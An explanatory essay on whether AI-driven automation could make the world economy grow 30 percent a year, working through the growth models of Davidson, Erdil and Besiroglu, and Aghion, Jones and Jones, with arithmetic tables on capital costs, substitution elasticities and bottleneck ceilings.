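# Can an economy keep growing 30 percent a year? Physical and institutional limits, and the arguments of Philippe Aghion and others

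## What growth of 30 percent a year would mean

The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether it could grow ten times as fast. Some standard models of growth yield 30 percent a year or more once machines can do all the work that people do. The French economist Philippe Aghion and two Americans, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, counter that a few tasks that nobody can speed up would hold back the rest of the economy. Other critics point to energy, waste heat, the years it takes to build a power plant, or the likelihood that governments and voters would intervene.

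### Output and productivity

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, the global equivalent of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), explains that GWP can be calculated either by adding up the value of all the goods and services people buy or by multiplying the number of people by their average income. The two methods roughly agree because whatever one person spends becomes someone else's income. The world's population grows by only about 1 percent a year, so growth of 30 percent would have to come almost entirely from rising income per person.

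Real growth is growth after taking out inflation. If every price and wage doubled and nothing else changed, output in dollars would double but real output would stay the same.

GWP measures the value of output, not its weight or the energy used to make it. A phone maker can double its output by making twice as many phones, or by making the same number of phones, each worth twice as much to buyers. So output can in principle double with no more steel or electricity. People disagree about how far value can grow without a matching rise in the use of materials and energy, and much of the argument about physical limits depends on this question.

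Output grows either because people use more inputs, such as workers and machines, or because they get more out of the same inputs. Economists call output per unit of combined inputs total factor productivity. A bakery that reschedules its ovens and makes 10 percent more bread with the same bakers and equipment has raised its total factor productivity by 10 percent. Economists treat total factor productivity as a measure of technology, though it also reflects better management and measurement error.

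### The arithmetic

At a growth rate *g*, output takes ln *N* / ln(1 + *g*) years to multiply by *N*.

| Output multiplied by | Years at 3 percent | Years at 30 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 23.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 77.9 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 155.8 | 17.6 |
| 1,000 | 233.7 | 26.3 |

Davidson illustrates growth of 30 percent a year by imagining past changes happening ten times as fast. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at that speed. Going from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years.

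Benjamin Jones sees such numbers as a reason for disbelief. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's work, he calculates that people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years. American income per person today is about 100 times the level at which people starve, so he argues that the world would have to repeat all the material progress in history ten times over within a generation. His 1,000 comes from rounding the doubling time to 2.5 years; 30 percent compounded annually for 25 years gives 706. The "ten times over" also depends on measuring progress in dollars rather than doublings. Income doubled 6.6 times between the starvation level and present-day America, and 25 years at 30 percent would add 9.5 doublings, which is more than in all of history but not ten times as many.

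Davidson replied to Jones that much of this growth would not require new kinds of goods. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while the world average income is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would require a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. This is a fair answer to the objection that nobody can imagine such wealth. But it assumes that machines could supply the services rich people now buy from other people, and it doesn't address goods in limited supply, such as seafront houses.

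### Where the threshold comes from

The figure of 30 percent came from an attempt to define a technology by its effects. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, was trying to forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning software with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she defined that impact as growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives her range as 20 to 30 percent a year. He takes the top of that range as his threshold and calls growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year "explosive growth", a term that is still used.

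In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research institute Epoch AI, define explosive growth as world output exceeding 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it climbed back to 84 the next year, it would have grown 40 percent but would still be below its level before the disaster.

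The 30 percent threshold is arbitrary, chosen as ten times a growth rate of 3 percent. An economy growing at 20 percent a year would fall short of it but still double in size every 3.8 years.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, another review of Davidson's report, Korinek asks "growth in what?" and notes that economists defined GDP from a human point of view. In Coefficient Giving's web edition of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson credits Korinek with the further idea that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow at 30 percent while the human economy that interacts with it does not.

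### Size, speed and duration

Some objections to explosive growth concern how large an economy can become, and others concern how fast it can get there. Sunlight is a limit on size. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as humanity uses. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy would reach that limit in about 234 years at 3 percent growth and in 26 years at 30 percent. Their figure for human energy use, 40 terawatts, is about double the usual estimate, but halving it would add only one more doubling, which takes two years and eight months at the faster rate. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calculates that an economy growing at 15 percent a year would gain only 133 years by going from the energy available on Earth to the whole output of the Sun.

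A limit on speed applies even while the economy is small. Benjamin Jones imagines an AI system whose theories can be tested only with a bigger particle collider. If the collider takes ten years to build, more sunlight won't shorten the wait. In that time, an economy growing 3 percent a year would become a third larger, while one growing 30 percent a year would reach almost fourteen times its original size. The objection to growth that fast is that the wait itself would slow it down. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must cap output eventually, but they ask whether any proposed limit binds early enough to keep growth from reaching 30 percent at all.

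A single year of growth above 30 percent satisfies Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, but a new technology might produce one without changing the long-run rate. If automation doubled output over two years, the economy would grow about 41 percent in each of them, and growth could then fall back to 3 percent. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which lasts. China provides an example of each on a smaller scale. It grew around 15 percent in its best years and, as Coefficient Giving reports, averaged 9.5 percent from 1979 to 2018. That sustained growth multiplied output more than thirtyfold, contributing far more than the best years did.

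### Why a very fast sector can add little

Real GDP growth is roughly the average of the growth rates of all goods and services, each weighted by its share of spending. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, explains in an Epoch AI podcast that the share spent on whatever is growing fastest often falls.

Whether a good's share of spending rises or falls as it becomes abundant depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one good can replace another. It is high for tea and coffee and close to zero for left and right shoes. If it is below 1, the good's price falls faster than the quantity people buy rises, so its share shrinks. If it is above 1, the share rises.

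In a hypothetical economy with two products, computing starts with 10 percent of spending and its output grows by 50 percent a year, while nursing has the other 90 percent and grows by 2 percent. The economy as a whole grows by 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2, or 6.8 percent, in the first year. After that, the ratio of spending on the two products is proportional to the ratio of their quantities raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

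| Years elapsed | Computing output (start = 1) | Growth of the economy if σ = 0.5 (computing's share) | Growth of the economy if σ = 2 (computing's share) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 6.8% (10%) | 6.8% (10%) |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.6% (3.4%) | 9.9% (17%) |
| 6 | 11.4 | 2.5% (1.1%) | 14.5% (26%) |
| 10 | 57.7 | 2.1% (0.2%) | 22.8% (43%) |

The technology is the same in both columns. With poor substitutes, computing adds almost nothing to growth within ten years, even though the economy makes 58 times as much of it. With good substitutes, the growth rate of the whole economy passes 30 percent a year after a little over 13 years.

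History has mostly looked like the first. Benjamin Jones describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine in 2018. Farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so even a large gain in a farmer's output now adds little to GDP. The number of calculations that a dollar buys has risen by more than 30 percent a year, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Spending shifts towards the things that improve slowly, a pattern that economists call the Baumol effect. The argument Aghion makes with the two Joneses relies heavily on this effect.

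Trammell adds that real GDP growth depends on the order of events, because the weights depend on what people were buying while each good was growing. Suppose two countries are identical in 1950 and identical again in 2025, but in one of them the smartphone came before the microwave oven. Their measured growth over the 75 years can differ, and by any amount unless tastes meet some very unrealistic conditions. He concludes that measured growth might stay moderate for a while even in an economy that machines were visibly transforming. This makes 30 percent growth a less reliable measure of economic transformation than it seems, though Trammell still thinks that growth ten times today's rate is more likely than not within fifty years.

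### Inputs that output can buy

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because a society can use part of this year's output to build more machines for next year. Land mostly is not, and workers in rich countries have not been for more than a century, because higher incomes there have brought smaller families.

Davidson gives the example of handing out a billion free laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. Output would rise, and a second billion would still help a little. After ten billion, another billion would do almost nothing, because each laptop needs a person to use it and there are only so many people. In the vocabulary above, laptops are accumulable, workers are not, and the elasticity of substitution between them is low. For machines and labour in the American economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates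 of 0.45 to 0.87, all below 1.

If factories could also produce AI systems able to do anything a person can do with a laptop, labour could be accumulated too, and the economy could use its output to buy more of every input to production. The models that give 30 percent growth depend on this assumption. The disagreement starts over whether it could hold for every task that matters, including those that need a body or a particular human being.

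Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 percent or more by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares his forecast with a scenario of about 2.2 percent growth, based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, allows for more than 5 percent if machines eventually take over nearly every task that holds output back. At a conference in September 2026, Aghion estimated that AI could add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, but said the gains would last only if competition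 policy, schools and labour-market institutions adapt, as 陈 (2026) reported in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*.

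## The case that 30 percent is reachable

Davidson builds his case on a deliberately extreme hypothetical in which Google announces tomorrow that it has developed robots able to do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. Firms could then buy labour as they now buy machines, and there would be a robot to use even his ten-billionth laptop. With this one change, most of economists' standard models predict growth far above today's. Some, which are also the easiest to follow, do so even if nobody invents anything from that day on.

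### Reinvestment with no new technology

If machines do all the work, output depends on the amount of capital alone. Economists write this as *Y* = *AK*. Here *K* is the value of all capital, robots and computers included, and *A* is the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year. People save a fraction *s* of output and spend it on new capital, while a fraction δ of the old capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by *sY* − δ*K* a year, and dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

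*g* = *sA* − δ

Growth doesn't slow as the economy gets larger, because the economy can use its output to make more of every input. An economy twice the size builds twice as many machines. Davidson uses the formula to answer people who point out that technology must someday hit a physical ceiling. *A* would then stop rising, but output could keep growing at *sA* − δ, which he thinks could be very high.

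Suppose people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth of 30 percent then requires *A* = (0.30 + 0.05) / 0.25 = 1.4, which means the economy would have to produce output worth 1.4 times its entire capital stock every year. The actual ratio in the United States was about 0.286 in 2019, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures of about $20 trillion for output and about $70 trillion for the capital stock.

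| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if people save 25 percent | Growth if people save 40 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.286 (United States, 2019) | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 35% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 51% |

At the American ratio, even a country that saved its entire output would grow by only 24 percent a year. To reach 30 percent, the yield on capital has to rise, about fivefold in this example.

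There is some reason to expect the yield to rise. If investors could buy workers as well as equipment, they would put their money into whichever was scarcer. The size of the rise would then depend on the price of a worker.

### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu put that price into a model. Output is proportional to *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3, where *L* counts workers, human or machine, and *K* now means everything else that people can build, such as vehicles and tools. There is no technological progress. Growth is fastest if 70 percent of investment goes into machine workers, and it then comes to about 1,262 × *s* / *c*^0.7, where *c* is the cost in dollars of a system that does the work of one average person. (They leave out wear, on the grounds that it is small next to growth of 30 percent.) Growth therefore reaches 30 percent a year if

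*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

A society that saved everything could afford to pay $150,000 for each machine worker. One that saved 20 percent could pay $15,000.

Their estimate of the cost is also $15,000. They use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, the leading data-centre chip when they wrote in 2023, cost about $30,000 and could perform four times as many. They assume that it runs at 40 percent of capacity for three years and uses another $30,000 of energy. If software could be as efficient as the brain, a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough, which is ordinary for Western countries and low for East Asian ones.

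The $15,000 figure is roughly right, though its derivation is loose. It spreads chip and energy costs over three years, which gives a cost per year of work, but the model's input should be the price of adding one worker to the stock. Since the chip does the work of 1.6 brains, its purchase price comes to about $19,000 per worker, which raises the required saving rate only to 23 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Three years of that trend after 2023 would bring their $15,000 down to about $6,500, and a saving rate of 11 percent would then be enough. But the trend doesn't reflect the demand that would come from trying to build hundreds of millions of machine workers. That demand could push prices up, and their calculation leaves this out. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have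 run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the number of people employed in the United States.

Several other errors could be larger than the fall in prices:

- Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain is 10^16 calculations a second. That would raise the cost to $150,000 and the required saving rate to 100 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 prices in that case.
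- Chips that last three years lose about a third of their value annually, which is hardly small next to 30 percent. With wear of 30 percent a year on all capital, the required saving rate doubles to 40 percent, a level that some East Asian countries have reached.
- Many jobs need a body. Industrial robot systems for tasks such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each in 2015. If half of all machine workers needed one at that price, the average cost would be $65,000 and people would have to save 56 percent of output.

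The model also equips its workers very thinly. American workers in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital each. A machine worker that costs $15,000 would have about $6,400 of other capital, a sixtieth as much. Output holds up fairly well under such a cut because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment at exactly 1, so that extra workers can make up for missing tools. But the American estimates given earlier are all lower, at 0.45 to 0.87. Here is what happens if those values go into the calculation, with the same starting point in 2019, the same $15,000 and still no wear:

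| Elasticity between workers and equipment | Yearly output per dollar of capital, machine workers included | Growth if people save 20 percent | Saving needed for 30 percent growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (their model) | 1.51 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.87 | 1.19 | 24% | 25% |
| 0.45 | 0.51 | 10% | 58% |

At the top of the range, the argument still works if the saving rate is somewhat higher. At the bottom, a country that saved 20 percent would grow by only 15 percent a year even if machine workers cost nothing, because it would run short of buildings and tools. It's unclear which value would apply, because the estimates describe an economy in which people use equipment built for people. Robots might also learn to make the equipment more cheaply, which would help at either end of the range. Still, 10 percent a year would be a transformation by any ordinary standard, and the model gives that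 figure with pessimistic values and no inventions.

Investment delays also lower the growth rate. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a typical delay of a little over three years reduces it from 30 percent to about 19 percent. They consider this reduction small compared with their other uncertainties. They don't strongly endorse the calculation as a whole, but they offer it as evidence that explosive growth is "not unlikely", which seems to be about the most it can support.

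The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar number much earlier, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, machines are at first so expensive that they do only the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage over people. As they get cheaper, they take over most jobs. Output grows by 4.3 percent a year before the change and afterwards at roughly the rate computing improves, which Hanson put at 40 percent. Growth in his model therefore depends on computers continuing to improve, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's economy could grow explosively even if hardware prices stopped falling.

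### Adding research

Machine workers could also do research. Erdil and Besiroglu's second model writes output as *Y* = *AK*^β, where *K* stands for everything that output can buy, machine workers included, and *A* is now total factor productivity. Spending on research, *I*, raises it:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−φ) × *I*^λ

The term *A*^(−φ) represents how progress gets harder as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when research spending rises. Doubling spending doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of the extra effort is wasted.

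The outcome depends on the ratio λ/φ, the percentage by which technology eventually improves for each extra 1 percent of research spending. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about 0.32 for the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). At that value, doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by 25 percent.

Now double everything. If β is 1, twice as many factories and machine workers make twice as much. Economists defend this value with what they call the replication argument: build an exact copy of every workplace, staff it, and you get a second copy of the output. Better technology adds another 25 percent, so output rises two and a half times. That larger output pays for a larger expansion in the next round, and growth accelerates. The condition for this is

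λ/φ + β > 1

With a ratio of 0.32, growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. Growth would still accelerate even if land or some other fixed input limited the economy so much that doubling everything else raised output by only 65 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think that existing estimates put β well above the threshold. They also note that the model already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so that difficulty is not an objection by itself, though it could turn out worse than the 0.32 implies.

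But growth may accelerate slowly. In the favourable case where β and λ are both 1 and nothing wears out, an economy settles into an accelerating path. Their equations then give a growth rate of about 4.1 divided by the number of years left until output becomes infinite. At 3 percent growth there are 137 years left, and at 30 percent there are 14. An economy that began on this path at today's 3 percent would therefore take about 124 years to reach 30 percent, and its output would grow about 13,000-fold along the way. If it began at 10 percent, it would take 27 years.

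So the research condition isn't enough to make the case for explosive growth this century without a large initial jump in growth, which cheap machine workers might provide. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that research may prove too hard, but they think it very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because these workers might be enough without any research. They also describe a third route, a single burst of growth from automating most tasks, whose size depends on how much the remaining essential tasks limit output.

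### Automating AI research first

AI companies already use AI systems to speed up AI research, and the feedback might start there, long before robots can do every job. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors and two kinds of feedback, technological and economic. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, as better software might speed up chip design, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

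They then run a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. This is a much weaker assumption than Davidson's fictional robots. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result, provided that the automation of tasks advances fast enough. With that condition they concede something to the critics, because much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how fast tasks will be automated. The question "growth in what?", raised by Korinek, one of the four authors, applies here too, since software could improve explosively well before the goods and services that people buy.

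Software is so favourable because, even with a fixed number of chips, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who write better software still. For this loop to speed up without new hardware, the return to research must exceed 1, meaning that doubling the effort more than doubles the quality of the software. In the economy as a whole, the return is only 0.32. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers behind it has grown. They find that the software has probably improved faster, which puts the return above 1. If that holds, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, on the same chips.

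Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this inference from past growth rates as conventional but raises a problem with it. Automation would multiply the number of researchers very suddenly, and a thousand researchers can't always do in one month what ten would do in a hundred, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. So λ could be well below 1 for a sudden increase in researchers, even if a slow increase over many years has yielded large gains.

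Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could keep AI progress accelerating without help from the others. The estimates are about 50 percent for software, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for the production of more chips. The software loop has the lowest estimate, although it can start soonest because it needs no new factories. None of these figures is the probability that gross world product will grow by 30 percent a year.

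Faster software progress would raise the growth rate in the earlier calculation by making machine workers cheaper. If better programs cut the price of a machine worker tenfold, to $1,500, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give growth of 150 percent a year at a saving rate of 20 percent. Something other than the price of workers would presumably limit growth long before it reached that rate.

Epoch AI has tried to combine these pieces in *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment model, which joins a technical forecast to a model of the economy. The first part forecasts AI development from the amount of computing power devoted to it. The second models how better AI automates more tasks. The third is a growth model in which people choose how much to invest and pay extra for expanding quickly, a cost missing from the simple formula *sA* − δ. Anyone can change the assumptions in an online version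 to see which ones produce explosive growth, but this doesn't establish which assumptions are true.

Some of the quantities in the theory have not yet been measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among its unfinished tasks estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included, and measuring the return to research when growth is not steady. The lack of the second measurement also affects the older models, because Bloom and colleagues estimated their 0.32 from decades in which the American economy grew at a fairly constant rate.

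### Infinite output

In many models with accelerating growth, output becomes infinite on a particular date. The growth literature calls this a Type II growth explosion. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of growth, joked that it's one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and quite another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Since infinite output is impossible, readers may doubt what these models imply about 30 percent growth.

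Davidson replies that scientific theories are often accurate within a certain range and wrong outside it. In these models, growth accelerates because more output buys more capital and better technology, which bring more output. On his account, the acceleration ends once the economy is using its physical resources as well as anyone could, because reinvestment then adds little. The models could still be right about the period before that.

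He adds that some models give explosive growth without infinite output. The formula *g* = *sA* − δ is the simplest example, since an economy growing 30 percent a year is finite at every date. If *A* improves steadily for reasons outside the model, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is still finite at every date (a Type I explosion). With a saving rate of 25 percent and wear of 5 percent, for instance, doubling *A* from 1.4 to 2.8 would raise growth from 30 to 65 percent.

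The reply works against Solow's joke, but it doesn't show that the models hold up to 30 percent growth. On the accelerating path worked out above, output becomes infinite only 14 years after growth reaches 30 percent, so the equations must fail fairly soon after that point, and they might fail before it. The six-year singularity of Davidson and colleagues needs the same caution. The date is a sign of strong feedback in the model, and the economy would leave the model's path at some unknown point before then.

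### The odds that the proponents give

For people who defend such a dramatic possibility, Davidson and the Epoch authors are rather cautious about it. In the conclusion of his 2021 report Davidson gives explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10 percent. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then leads to explosive growth. Those are lower bounds. An appendix gives his actual best guesses, which he rounded, so that they add up to slightly more than 100:

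| Growth of gross world product per person up to 2100 | Davidson's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Above 30 percent for more than ten years | about 30% |
| No explosive growth, but above 5 percent for more than 20 years | about 8% |
| Between 1.5 and 5 percent, as in recent times | about 25% |
| Near the bottom of the recent range or below it | about 40% |

He thought slow growth was more likely than explosive growth, because a population that stops growing would supply fewer researchers. He also warned that on a different day he might have put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. Economists in the survey he consulted were far more sceptical. Each thought there was a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100, although nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI.

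Davidson thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that a bottleneck other than labour, such as regulation or the time it takes to run experiments, would prevent 30 percent growth. His main reason is that the rewards for removing bottlenecks would be huge, and that a single country willing to remove them would be enough. He says in the same passage that he has spent very little time on the issue, which is the point on which most of his critics disagree with him.

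Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", meaning a probability of 33 to 66 percent, if AI arrives that can do most or all of the work people do. They call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. Their estimate is higher than Davidson's 30 percent, but it is for an outcome that is easier to reach. They assume this AI arrives, and they count a single year of growth above the threshold, whereas Davidson's table requires more than ten.

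Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at even odds of explosive growth by assessing nine objections to it. They judge five of them "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a chance of 10 to 33 percent each, and the other four "very unlikely", or 1 to 10 percent. If the objections were independent, with a 20 percent chance for each of the five and 5 percent for each of the four, the probability that none of them blocks explosive growth would be only 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they aren't independent. If very large numbers of capable machine workers are good at solving problems in general, they will get round shortages of energy and land as well as technical obstacles. If they are less useful, several obstacles will hold at once. This correlation raises the probability that all nine objections fail. The argument is sensible, but it makes their even odds depend on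 a guess about how much intelligence can accomplish, and they list the economic value of superhuman intelligence among the questions they can't answer.

These odds date from 2021 and 2023. Davidson's first report used only a toy model for the feedback from AI research into the supply of AI workers. His later papers, with Eth and with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, work out this mechanism in detail and strengthen the case that progress in AI could accelerate. Whether bottlenecks in the rest of the economy would limit growth is a separate question, to which he had given little time.

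## Aghion, Jones and Jones: essential tasks that are hard to improve

Aghion, Jones and Jones circulated *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* in 2017, four years before Davidson's report, and published it as a book chapter in 2019. In it they work out how much a single bottleneck could matter. They argue that growth ends up depending on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however fast everything else gets better.

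The chapter discusses growth explosions in general, and Davidson applied it to the 30 percent question. His list of objections includes "automation limits", "search limits" and "Baumol tasks", all names from the chapter, and he finds them partially convincing. Aghion's own forecast covers only the next decade, so we can't tell from it what he thinks is possible later.

### The task model

Making anything takes a long list of tasks, and in the model either a worker or a machine does each one. Before engineers automate a task, each unit of it takes a unit of labour. Afterwards a unit of capital will do instead. Output is

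*Y* = *A* × (average of *X*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where *X* is the amount done of each task and *A* is the general level of technology. The number ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *e* = 1/(1 − ρ). Aghion and colleagues take ρ to be negative, which puts *e* below 1. (The printed equation has the sign the wrong way round, a misprint that Charles Jones corrects in an annotated copy on his website.)

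Suppose a restaurant has two equally important tasks, cooking and serving, and *e* is 0.5. If the cooks become ten times as productive and the waiters' productivity doesn't change, output rises by 82 percent. Even if cooking became unlimited, output would at most double, because the same waiters would still have to serve the food.

Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that this is because a person must still decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

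Two forces determine how much of the economy's income goes to machines. If β is the share of tasks that machines do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the number of workers, then

capital's income / labour's income = (β / (1 − β))^(1/*e*) × (*K*/*L*)^(−(1−*e*)/*e*)

Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while adding more machines lowers it through the Baumol effect. At *e* = 0.5, capital receives a third of income when half of tasks are automated and there are two units of capital per worker. It would still receive a third with 90 percent of tasks automated and 162 units of capital per worker.

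### Steady growth with almost everything automated

In the chapter's main simulation, people start out doing every task, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. The share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at a constant rate and capital's share of income levels off near one third. People do fewer and fewer tasks, but those tasks are essential and expensive, so labour still earns about two thirds of GDP.

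It's easy to reproduce this with round numbers. Suppose *e* is 0.5, people invest 21 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital would yield one unit of output a year if machines did everything. The long-run outcome then depends on how fast automation spreads:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Capital's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- |
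| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 43% |
| 4% | 8% | 62% |
| 8% or more | 16% | 100% |

The first row resembles the American economy of the twentieth century, which Aghion and colleagues wanted to explain. In the last row, automation is fast enough to overcome the Baumol effect. Workers stop mattering for output, and growth follows the formula *sA* − δ from the reinvestment model, here 0.21 − 0.05. In a footnote, the chapter credits the economist Pascual Restrepo with working out this exception. The share of one third therefore applies to gradual automation and doesn't by itself show that growth would stay steady if automation were fast.

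The simulation also assumes that machines never improve. The chapter gives farm equipment as a counterexample, which went from the plough to the tractor, the combine harvester and then satellite guidance. Aghion and colleagues say that growth would generally not be balanced if machines improved as well as automation spreading. In another of their simulations, capital's share stays constant for 150 years while growth accelerates throughout. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at a task as they accumulate data about it. In that model, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect even when tasks are poor substitutes, so capital's share rises.

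### Type I and Type II explosions

Aghion and colleagues consider both kinds of growth explosion, Type I, where output stays finite at every date, and Type II, where it doesn't. Which one the model gives depends on what machines take over:

| What machines do | Result in the chapter |
| --- | --- |
| All production of goods, while technology improves at a steady rate | Type I |
| All research, even if people still make the goods | Type II, if each advance speeds up the next |
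| A large enough part of both, with *e* exactly 1 | Type II |
| Only part of either, with *e* below 1 | No explosion |

In a simple version of the second row, technology improves itself. If the growth rate of *A* equals *A*^φ and φ is positive, each advance speeds up the next, and *A* becomes infinite after 1/(φ*g*) years, where *g* is the current growth rate. For φ = 0.5, that is 67 years at 3 percent growth and 7 years at 30 percent. If φ is zero or negative, for example because ideas get harder to find, *A* does not become infinite in finite time.

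The third row is surprising because it allows output to become infinite while people still do some of the work. In the chapter's example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output explodes if technology raises it strongly enough. The last step of the published proof is wrong. Charles Jones marks the error in his annotated copy and thanks Phil Trammell, who found it and supplied a correct proof. Jones also links to a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The theorem still holds, but it requires an elasticity of exactly 1.

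In a fourth example, a superintelligent AI improves its own thinking without limit. Aghion and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, so unlimited thinking alone might raise output only modestly. Output would explode if the AI could also find ways to improve physical work without limit.

They then raise four objections to their own examples. Two concern research, where ideas may run out and innovators may lose their reward. The other two concern production, and later arguments about weak links rely mostly on these.

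### If one task stays with people

The argument from automation limits depends on three premises: some task will always require a person, the economy cannot do without that task (so *e* between it and everything else is below 1), and the supply of people who do it is more or less fixed. If all three hold, output has a ceiling that we can calculate.

Suppose the tasks left to people earn a share *h* of all income today, and everything else becomes free and unlimited. Spending then shifts to the human tasks until they earn all the income. In the task model, multiplying output by *N* while the human tasks stay fixed multiplies their share by *N*^((1−*e*)/*e*). The share can rise only from *h* to 1, so output can rise at most by a factor of

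*h*^(−*e*/(1−*e*))

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive this formula and apply it to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. With *e* = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2 percent. They also consider automating all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which is half of all work and earns about a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in this work would raise GDP by about 19 percent (their draft has 18). At 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

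The ceiling is very sensitive to *e*. The table shows the ceiling when human tasks earn 10 percent of income. The last column covers the more realistic case in which everything else grows by 50 percent a year instead of becoming unlimited overnight.

| *e* | Ceiling on output | Years at 30 percent growth to reach it | Years of growth above 30 percent if everything else grows by 50 percent a year |
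| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 9 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 20 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 35 | 16 |

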